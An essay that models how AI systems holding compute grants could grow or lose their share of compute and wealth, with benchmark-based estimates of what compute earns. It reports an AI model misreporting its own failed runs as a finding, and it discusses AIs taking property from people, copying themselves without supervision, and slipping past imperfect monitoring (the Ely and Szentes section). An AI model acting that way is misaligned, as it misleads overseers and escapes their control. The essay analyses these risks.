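A holder that uses up a fixed quantity of compute each year has an *s* of zero, so its share of total compute shrinks at the full rate *g*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* puts the growth of AI compute at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips, so one millionth of it is about 15 chips. If growth continued at 3.3-fold a year, a fixed grant of 15 chips would be 0.3 millionths of the total after one year and 0.03 millionths after three.

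Growth may be slowing. According to Epoch AI, new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in the total stock slowed to that pace, a fixed grant would lose about 94% of its share in three years, compared with 97% at the faster pace.

Reinvestment can't do much about this for now. A holder that used a 20% return to buy more chips at constant prices would still lose almost two thirds of its share of the world's compute each year. The stock is growing this fast because companies are buying chips with money from elsewhere, and a holder with only its grant can't match that spending. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so their combined share grew by about 7% a year. Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%, even though their chips must have multiplied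 several times over.

A grantor could prevent the decline by promising a fixed fraction of the world's compute instead of a fixed quantity. The holder would keep its share without saving, and any savings would add to it. But the grantor's costs would rise quickly. If the world's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, a grant of eight chips would grow to about 290 in three years. A grant that tracks the cost of upkeep would be much cheaper and still let the holder reinvest all its other income.

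A holder's shares of the world's compute and wealth can also move separately, even in opposite directions. While investors are investing heavily in data centers, a holder might lose most of its compute share but keep a steady wealth share. Its wealth share matters more for what it can buy, while its compute share matters more for how much of the world's AI thinking it does.

### Humans and machines as entities that absorb resources

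Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, models both humans and machines as "entities" that absorb resources to maintain themselves or multiply, and that supply labor in return. Standard growth models instead treat people as owners and consumers, and machines as their property. In an account by the Darden School of Business, Korinek says that people consume food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same."

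In the model, output depends on human labor, machine labor and a factor *T* that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy:

Y = F(A^h × L^h, A^m × L^m, T)

The *A*s are the productivity of humans and machines, and the *L*s are the amounts of labor they supply. Together, the two groups absorb all the output. Each group grows or shrinks depending on how much each of its members absorbs.

Korinek then asks which combinations of human and machine populations could last. Suppose that a machine absorbs six units of output a year. If adding it raises output by only five, humans have one unit less, and the two groups compete for resources. If it raises output by eight, humans have two units more, and Korinek calls the machines symbiotic. But *T* is fixed, so each further machine tends to add less than the last. A machine population that helped humans at first could therefore grow until it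 no longer did, unless something stopped it.

Whether anything stops it depends on who commands the resources. Within a system of property rights, Korinek writes, AI agents can command what they start out with and what they accumulate by being more productive or more patient. A compute guarantee adds to what an agent starts with and also makes accumulation easier, since an agent can wait more easily when its upkeep is free. Outside the property system, machines could also gain resources by outwitting people or by force. Computer viruses, which nobody thinks are conscious, already take computing time this way.

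Korinek also points out that the things machines need get cheaper faster than the things people need. A machine therefore earns a higher real interest rate than a person does, when returns are measured by what each needs to buy. If compute gets 30% cheaper in a year, a dollar held as cash buys 43% more of it the next year. That gives a holder who wants compute a good reason to wait, though the recent rise in rental prices shows that waiting can also leave the holder able to buy less.

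His policy options for protecting people include a regular subsistence income, which is the human equivalent of a compute guarantee, and reserving some property for humans only. The danger he wants to address comes from scarcity of the fixed factor, so reserving land or energy would help more than reserving machines.

### Why full automation might let capital pile up

In the past, when rich people have accumulated more capital per worker, each unit has earned less (*r* in the share equation has fallen), and workers have earned more because they had more equipment to use. Trammell and Patel give the example of a third hammer, which isn't much use to someone with two hands. As a result, income from capital has stayed between about 20% and 40% of total income in developed countries.

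The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't substitute easily for labor, a result that was quite consistent for the United States. But they think he will be right once machines can do all the work. Additional robots would no longer need workers to operate them, so returns could stay high however much capital there was, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

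Income inequality could then still level off if everyone paid the same tax rate, avoided shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. In that case, everyone's wealth would grow at *g*. But Trammell and Patel expect some people to keep saving more than others, so their incomes will pull further ahead. They also expect large investors to earn higher returns, because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and closed to small savers. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

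That puts a small holder with a compute grant at a disadvantage. In the numerical example, if large owners earned 20% and the grant holder only 14%, the holder's share of total wealth would shrink even if it saved everything it earned. The forum post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* describes an extreme case in which everyone has equally good AI to invest for them. The fastest compounder absorbs the rest, and shares depend on starting capital and early luck. The post makes the large assumption that a company run by copies of one AI never gets too big to manage.

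Trammell and Patel suggest that anyone who starts far behind should take unusually large risks, because they have no other hope of catching up, even though they will probably go bust. A compute guarantee makes this advice easier to follow, since a system that loses everything on a bad investment keeps running and can try again with next year's surplus. Trammell and Patel also expect the future to favor owners who can bind themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and note that AIs may find such commitments easier to make than people do.

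If nobody wants this outcome, one remedy is a minimum spending rule, like the one that requires US foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. In the numerical example, a 5% rule would exactly cancel the gain of a holder who otherwise reinvests everything. At much higher returns, as Trammell and Patel say, it would have little effect.

### Depreciation and the limits of accumulation

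In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but disputes that it would reach 100%. People stop adding to capital when the next machine earns less than depreciation plus the return they want for waiting. If depreciation is 30% and people want 3% for waiting, the required return is 33% a year. For capital's share to reach 100%, returns would have to stay above that level forever, however much capital had accumulated. A shortage of land could end the accumulation. So could AI progress, because faster improvement in new machines makes older ones lose value sooner. Albrecht thinks capital might end up with 70% or 80% of income, with people still earning the rest.

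For a compute holder, this is mostly a reason to expect slower growth. Suppose accumulation has reached Albrecht's limit and capital returns 4% a year after depreciation, in an economy that grows 2% a year. A holder who reinvests everything still increases its share of wealth by about 2% a year, which doubles the share in 35 years and takes it from one millionth to 1% in about 460. Wages would matter too, because people could save out of them, and even an owner of all the world's capital would get only 70% or 80% of the world's income.

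Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* is more critical of this kind of modeling. Mowshowitz agrees that inequality would grow without bound on Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but says they also rely on unstated assumptions that humans stay in control, keep most of the capital and have their property respected at any scale. If AIs may own property, he expects them to end up with all of it, since the best returns would go to AIs told to seek them. He finds it funny that their essay discusses charitable trusts as future owners but leaves out AIs. He adds that if humans still held a lot of wealth they could no longer defend, AIs might take it while respecting each other's property.

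I find the point about property rights stronger than the point about returns. The share equation doesn't imply that AIs would invest better than people who hire equally good AIs. An AI owner would gain share by spending less, and perhaps by not paying for advice. But the equation assumes secure ownership, and the AI's share can only keep growing if it keeps its property. If a holder faced a 1% chance each year of losing everything to a government, a thief or a change of policy, it would have about a 16% chance of lasting the 184 years it needs to reach a 1% share.

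### Machines that make more machines

In the models discussed so far, the machines that gain are the ones that save. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how a similar process could happen even if no machine owns anything.

The model economy has a fixed supply of electricity and machines that use it to produce either new machines or goods for people. Machines wear out after one period, so on average each has to make one replacement. Software determines how a machine divides its output. A machine with setting *h* first makes *h* new machines, then uses any remaining capacity to make goods. It also copies its software onto every machine it makes. Firms can't change the software, but they decide how much electricity to buy for each machine.

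The best setting of *h* for people is 1. Suppose a machine gets enough electricity to produce 1.5 units. With *h* at 1, it makes one replacement and half a unit of goods. A copying error then produces a machine with *h* at 1.1, which makes 1.1 machines and only 0.4 units of goods. If each of its descendants gets the same amount of electricity, there will be about 117 of them after 50 generations.

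Whether they do get it depends on how well buyers can read the machines' software. If buyers can read it perfectly, the market can price machines with *h* above 1 at zero. A firm that ran one would be spending money on electricity to make worthless machines, so it buys less electricity and the faulty line dies out. If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine gets the same price and the same electricity, and the faulty line takes over. Eventually there are so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to make one copy of itself. This outcome is stable because no new error can do better, and it leaves people with no goods.

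The surprising result is for the intermediate case, in which buyers see how many machines each machine made, plus random noise that never exceeds a certain size. Normal machines make one, so any reading within the noise range around one looks normal. Ely and Szentes make the harshest assumption they can about errors, that all copies from a machine with an abnormal reading are destroyed. If a faulty machine makes *h* copies, the expected number that survive is *h* times the chance that its reading looks normal. For a small enough error, that chance falls more slowly than *h* rises, so the expected number of surviving copies increases with *h*.

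For example, suppose the noise is at most 0.1 either way, with small deviations more likely than large ones (a triangular distribution). A machine that makes 1.05 copies gets caught 12.5% of the time, which leaves 0.92 copies on average, so its line dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gets caught only 0.5% of the time, which leaves 1.005 copies on average, so its line spreads. Better monitoring can stop that line, but one with a smaller excess still spreads. Unless monitoring is perfect, the only stable outcome is the one where machines make nothing but machines.

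The theorem doesn't include a timetable, which could matter a lot. In the example, the most successful error takes about 140 generations to double its share of the machines. If the noise were ten times smaller, it would take about 14,000. People who noticed goods getting scarce would have plenty of time to respond, but the model includes no government or engineers who could intervene. It also assumes that machines pass on their own software. If a factory installed a fresh copy from one master file on every new machine, as a company can do with an AI model today, errors would not build up across generations.

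A compute guarantee that covered every copy of a system could make the problem worse. When buyers see everything, faulty machines die out because nobody will pay for their electricity, but this guarantee would pay for it anyway. A guarantee that covered a single system but not its copies would leave the market's check on copying in place, which is another argument for the limits on reproduction that Bostrom and Shulman want.

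### Breeding compared with natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich doubt that competition will breed selfish AI. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued that AI systems will vary, copy their traits and compete, and that natural selection will therefore favor selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet these minimal conditions, but argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet selection produced the opposite of selfishness in them because breeders kept the obedient dogs and killed the ones that bit.

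Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies doesn't have to change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its makers don't understand how it works. Domesticated AI could also be dangerous, since an army could breed it to be lethal. And if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, they would have "gone feral," which Boudry and Friederich agree would be very dangerous.

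They don't discuss Ely and Szentes, whose machines fall somewhere between the dog and the feral animal. Firms want goods and try to select machines that produce them, but the machines copy themselves. Faulty machines spread because firms can't identify them, not because anyone prefers them. So a breeder's good intentions aren't enough unless the breeder also controls the copying or can see very clearly what is being copied.

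The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar point. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in an open environment without humans choosing, and they worry about both. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers select for traits like milk or wool, which have no effect on whether the farmer stays in charge, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may erode their control.

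Boudry answers in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the world is further from the ecosystem scenario than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. They respond in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers can judge complex systems only by how those systems behave, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so.

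These experiments establish that AI systems can copy themselves, but not that they can form a population that lives and evolves on its own. Such a population would also need to buy or steal the compute it runs on. If a compute guarantee pays for one named system under someone's supervision, that system stays domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Transferable credits that can be spent on copies would give the holder some control over reproduction, and copies that are good at getting more credits would become more common.

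### Losing ground and getting poorer

Humans could lose most of their share of the economy and still get much richer. If the holder in the table who reinvests half its income represented all of humanity, its share would fall by 92% over 50 years, but its wealth would grow at 10% a year to about 150 times its starting level. Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a thousand times what he has now, with no aging or death, in a world where other people own galaxies.

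In Hanson's growth model, wages collapse, but human incomes can still rise if humans keep a fixed share of the capital. With output growing at 45% a year and the human population at 1.5%, income per person from that share would grow at more than 43% a year. People would have to save enough to keep the share fixed, and those who started without any capital would need to be given some. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel. Mowshowitz expects that a very small tax could support everyone in such a rich economy, if humans could still collect it.

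Keeping the capital isn't always enough to let people keep consuming, though. In Ely and Szentes's model, people own every firm and all the electricity to the end but still have nothing to consume, because the price of both has fallen to zero. Hanson's result depends on capital continuing to produce things people want.

What people want to buy also matters. If their wealth grows at 10% a year and the price of land rises with the economy at 15%, they can afford more of nearly everything that machines make, but about 5% less land each year. After 50 years, their wealth would buy only 8% as much land as at the start. For land, energy and anything else in fixed supply, a smaller share means a smaller amount, and if food depends on these, people with growing fortunes could eventually struggle to afford it. Political power may work the same way. Mowshowitz doesn't object to inequality as such,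 but he thinks people are often right to fear it, because enough wealth turns into power, which is in limited supply.

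## Controlled tests of how much thinking and finished work compute buys

The growth models take a machine's earnings as given. Controlled tests can measure how much more work an AI system finishes when it has more compute and how often a client would accept the result, which partly determine those earnings. The first few dollars of compute spent on a task usually bring a much higher return than later dollars. A system with a large grant would therefore do better to take on more tasks than to keep thinking about one, if it could find enough of them.

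### Longer reasoning, more attempts, teams and speed

Models reason by writing tokens, so the simplest way to use more compute is to let a model write more before it answers. Developers offer this as an effort setting. Brandrums, a marketing blog, lists scores for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, the score rose from 75.0% at low effort to 80.4% at a very high setting, a relative gain of 7%. The gain was larger on FrontierCode Diamond, a much harder coding test, where the score nearly tripled from 11.5% to 30.9%.

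At some point, extra compute stops helping. On Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending machine business, Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than maximum effort, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Compute can also pay for many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

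1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success, ten give 89% and twenty give 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave an open DeepSeek model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software problems. A single attempt solved 15.9% of them, and 250 attempts solved 56%. If every problem had been equally hard and every attempt independent, twenty attempts would have solved 97%.

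The software in that experiment came with tests that could identify a correct solution. Without such tests, there has to be another way to choose among the attempts, and Brown and colleagues found that automatic methods such as majority voting stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. Generating many attempts is therefore more useful for programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can recognize a good answer, than for work such as writing a marketing plan.

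In a team of copies, each copy does a different part of the work. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model, released in November 2026, coordinating hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, on engineering work that runs for days. How much a team helps depends on whether the work can be split up. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared 180 combinations of models and team structures. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which has many parts that can run side by side. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that even much larger swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains in ability.

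Copies that work for separate clients avoid the problem because they don't need to coordinate. A thousand copies can translate a thousand unrelated documents in about the time one copy takes to translate one document. This is the only use of surplus compute in which output grows in proportion to compute as long as there are more clients to serve.

The remaining option is to run the AI faster. Shulman and Bostrom expected twice the hardware to give about twice the thinking in a day, but current prices are less favorable. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token. A customer who ran it nonstop at top speed would spend five times as much per day for 2.5 times the thinking. Running more copies at ordinary speed would give the same amount of thinking for half the price, so fast mode makes sense mainly when the result loses value quickly.

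Switching to a newer model often speeds up work more than increasing the budget does. In OpenAI's simulations of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### How cost rises with the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, but so has the compute used to achieve them. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold.

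Ord calculates the cost of AI work per hour of the human work it replaces. If a model completes a task for $20 that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10. Using a METR chart of time horizon against spending per task, he marks a "sweet spot" on each model's curve where this hourly cost is lowest. Past it, each extra dollar adds less to the length of task the model can complete. The curve eventually becomes nearly flat, and Ord marks a saturation point where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. If the curve kept that slope, doubling the horizon would cost about a thousand times as much.

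| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |

On these figures, a two-hour task costs GPT-5 about $240, nearly 25 times the roughly $10 cost of a 45-minute task. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly costs, so Ord concludes that METR's trend partly reflects increasingly heavy spending and that practical use will lag behind the trend.

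The absolute numbers are probably much too high. Ord acknowledges that METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an unusually expensive model. He also divides the budget a model is allowed per task by the model's time horizon. That budget has to cover the longest tasks that contribute to the horizon, which may be four hours long, while the horizon itself may be only 1.6 hours. Most successful runs use far less than the budget. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach that range.

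METR's data on individual runs support a more optimistic view. Near the time horizon of a recent leading model, a successful run costs roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and that fraction has not risen from one generation to the next. Even with spending on each task capped at 1/32 of the human price, the horizon would still have doubled about every three months. The successful runs may make models look cheaper than they are, since models succeed more often on tasks that are cheap for them. But a client could set a low spending limit, keep the successful results and give the failed tasks to a person.

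The 3% figure describes the average cost of work a model can already do, while Ord's curves show what more spending adds on tasks at the limit of its ability. A grant holder deciding how to use its surplus should consider both, and spend a dollar or two on each of many routine tasks before spending $240 on a hard one.

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, mainly helps by letting models make use of longer outputs, and that the cost of those outputs recurs every time someone runs the model. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more of this training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that data on this training are limited and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, so the burden may be temporary.

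Reliability limits long tasks more stubbornly than price does. Suppose an agent costs *c* dollars per hour of human work replaced, and its chance of success halves with every *h* hours of task length. If it starts again after each failure, and checking is free, the cost of one success on a task of *t* hours is

*c* × *t* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

Let *c* be $4 and *h* two hours, and suppose a person charges $120 an hour. An eight-hour task then costs $512 per success with the agent and $960 with the person. A 16-hour task costs about $16,400 with the agent and $1,920 with the person. Their costs are equal for a task of just under ten hours. Halving the price of compute lengthens this break-even task by only two hours, while doubling *h* lengthens it to almost 20. On this model, cheaper compute does little to make an unreliable agent economical for long projects.

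### The bills for two large projects

HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist forgery even by quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, or nearly $1,700 an hour. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

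In the example of an eight-GPU grant, the surplus compute was worth $168,000 a year at rental prices. A holder that sold the surplus could afford one project like this a year, with some money left over, but might not earn anything from it. Nobody had commissioned the attack on HAWK, so a holder working on its own account would have had to risk most of a year's surplus without knowing whether there was a flaw to find.

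GitHub rewrote the program that runs its Copilot agent in the programming language Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) reports that this took about three and a half months and that one engineer drove most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

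If that team had been five people costing $250,000 a year each, the old way would have cost $1.25 million to $2.5 million, or 10 to 21 times the AI bill. Adding three and a half months of the engineer's time at the same rate brings the new cost to about $193,000 and lowers the ratio to 6 to 13 times. Counting the rest of the team's time would lower it further. GitHub also knew exactly what it wanted, because the old program already existed.

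### The falling price of a given result

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

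The decline was slower for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 66% a quarter when that level is new and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of about 3-fold a year on a mathematics competition and another of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

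Readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised two good objections. Nils H. Lehr commented that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy to users. Another reader expected the price of finished work, which includes retries and a person who signs off on the result, to fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score. That is very likely, since the price of a human reviewer's time hasn't fallen 13-fold.

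When results become cheaper to produce, each GPU-hour of a compute grant yields more work, but each piece sells for less. Suppose an hour produces ten short reports that sell for 27.4 cents each, or $2.74 in all. A year later, better models let the same hour produce 130 reports. If competition has pushed the price down by the same factor, each report sells for about 2 cents, so the hour yields 13 times as much work but still brings in $2.74.

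A holder that can run only itself would fall behind quickly. If better models caused the whole 13-fold drop, the $168,000 surplus in the example would earn about $13,000 from work after one year and $1,000 after two, a far greater disadvantage than the threefold one considered earlier.

If the price of newly possible work followed its cost and fell 66% a quarter, work that sells for $1,000 now would sell for $340 in three months and $116 in six. Grant holders that started selling immediately would therefore earn the most. A holder that wants results for its own purposes has a reason to wait, since it could get the same answer later for much less.

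### How many workers a stock of chips can run

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks that its models could already do. It started with about 480,000 H100-equivalent chips used for inference, and combined their likely output with data on ChatGPT use to get around 19 trillion tokens a day. The next step was to convert tokens into working days, which it did in two ways:

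- People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, OpenAI's chips could do the thinking of 80 million workers.
- GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a METR task that took a person an hour. That is 0.8 million to 8 million tokens for a working day, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

The combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing by the number of chips gives about 15 workers per H100, with a range from less than one to more than 600. The undated newsletter *Compute as People* reached a similar figure from different METR research. It estimates that an H100 does an hour of expert work in about half an hour, again only on tasks that models already solve. A chip running 24 hours a day would do the work of six people on eight-hour shifts.

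The seven surplus GPUs in the running example could therefore replace roughly 40 to 100 people on suitable tasks. The surplus is worth $14,000 a month, which would buy fewer workers if spent on a company's model. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the cost of one AI worker at about $691 to $1,440 a month on the leading models of early 2026, which implies nearly 58 million output tokens. Those tokens would cost about $2,300 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, so $14,000 would pay for six workers using Fable 5.2, or about 16 using a model at $15 per million. These numbers are lower than 40 to 100 partly because the conversions are uncertain and partly because the model's owner charges more than the cost of the chips. DeepSeek V3.2, a much cheaper open model, would cost only $24 a month per worker, but 01.me considers it too weak to complete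 the tasks reliably.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to calculate how much labor the world's AI chips could supply. They estimated that the chips could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, or 8 billion with the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each agent counts as 4.2 employees because it works around the clock rather than 40 hours a week.

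Hardware is also getting better at running AI agents. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) compares that 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running agents with a 2.6-fold increase in raw computing capacity. An average unit of compute could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A grant defined by the amount of inference could capture more of this improvement than a grant of particular chips, which would miss most of it.

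Demand for so much labor is uncertain. Li and Bye calculate that using only 20% of the compute to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. Prices would presumably have to fall, or many agents would go unused. For now, though, Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

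Shiller suggests that if compute became plentiful, large numbers of digital minds could each contribute a small amount of value to big projects. A grant would still buy many workers in that case, but each additional worker wouldn't earn much.

### Freelance work and the Remote Labor Index

Estimates of digital workers count only tasks that models can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do jobs that clients have already paid for. It uses 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Each project consists of the client's brief, any files needed and the work a human professional delivered. An AI agent gets the brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects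 that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of tasks. Among the failures, 45.6% involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. By November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's success rate was more than double the 17.9% of Fable 5.1, the model it replaced, and its output tokens cost 20% less. Extra thinking by the older model is not known to have had a similar effect.

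The projects had cost clients more than $140,000 and taken professionals more than 6,000 hours, an average of about $580 and 25 hours per project. If clients pay only for acceptable work, and the projects an agent completes acceptably are worth the average amount, Fable 5.2 would earn about $240 per attempt, while the best agent of October 2025 would have earned about $15.

Neither set of results includes compute costs, so they can only be estimated roughly. If Fable 5.2 uses as many tokens per hour of human work as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, a 25-hour project takes 2.5 million to 25 million tokens. At $40 per million, that costs $100 to $1,000, so each dollar of compute would earn between 24 cents and $2.40. The real figure could be outside this range, because the tasks are different and the estimate leaves out the cost of input. Still, the estimate is a reason to be cautious about the very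 high ratios for software, since freelancers in the index earned only about $23 an hour and an expensive model may not be much cheaper.

The index also leaves out a good deal of freelance work, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking with the client or working in a team. Each agent also started with a brief from someone who had already decided to hire, so the index doesn't test whether an agent could find clients, which it would have to do if it were in business for itself.

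### GDPval and the cost of checking

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) covers more conventional office work, drawn from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person on 47.6% of tasks, and GPT-5 did so on 38.8%.

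The latest scores mostly come from a different version, GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing their work against each other's. Vellum reports scores on the second edition of 1853 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1824 for Claude Opus 5. If the points work like chess ratings, a 29-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. These scores can help a buyer choose between models, but they don't measure how often a client would accept a model's work in place of a person's.

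The original study is more useful for the conversion argument because it includes costs. An expert took nearly seven hours over a typical task, worth about $361. GPT-5 was about 474 times cheaper, which puts its cost at roughly 76 cents. But an expert also needed almost two hours, worth about $86, to check the result. If the client tries GPT-5 once, checks the work and has a person redo it when it isn't good enough, the expected cost is

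$0.76 + $86 + (1 − 0.388) × $361 ≈ $308

This is only 1.2 times cheaper than hiring a person from the start. If a person still checked everything, a model that never failed would lower the cost to about $87, which limits the saving to about fourfold. Making the compute free would save another 76 cents.

The same numbers give the most a client should pay for one attempt. With *w* as the chance that the work is good enough, *H* the human price and *R* the cost of checking, it is

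*w* × *H* − *R*

For GPT-5, that is $140 − $86, or $54, which is still about 70 times the cost of the compute. At a success rate of 80%, the client could pay up to $203. A seller with no competitors might charge close to these prices. But anyone can use GPT-5, so competition would push the price of an attempt toward 76 cents and leave nearly all the saving with the client.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues against choosing tasks by their share of the economy, because AI's value is concentrated in a few fields and many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. Its own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. Focusing on high-value fields is sensible for a grant holder too. An hour of compute spent on chip design might earn many times what it would earn on routine office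 work, at least until other sellers notice and start competing for the same work.

Real workplace tasks are harder for AI models than self-contained ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work if a human had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs gave no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including newer ones, met the employee standard.

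A worker who meets 65% of the requirements doesn't earn 65% of the pay, because someone else has to find and fix the rest. Income can therefore jump when a model's work becomes acceptable. Epoch AI removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its own work.

### What a dollar of compute could earn

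Several of these tests let readers compare the cost of compute with the price of the human work it might replace, but none reports both what a client paid an AI system and what the system's compute cost.

| Work | Human price | Compute cost | Human price per dollar of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hour software task with GPT-5, from Epoch AI | $50–100 | $1–10 | $5–100 |
| Successful METR tasks near a model's time horizon | varies | about 3% of human price | about $33 |
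| One hour of expert work, from *Compute as People*, at $2.74 per GPU-hour | $120 | $1.37 | about $88 |
| GDPval task with GPT-5, before checking | $361 | about $0.76 | about $474 |
| GitHub's rewrite, assuming a five-person team | $1.25–2.5 million | $120,000 | $10–21 |

Taken literally, these ratios would make a compute grant very valuable. If an hour of expert work takes half a GPU-hour, the 61,320 surplus GPU-hours in the running example would do 122,640 hours of expert work. At $120 an hour, that work would be worth $14.7 million a year, almost 90 times the $168,000 from renting out the same GPU-hours.

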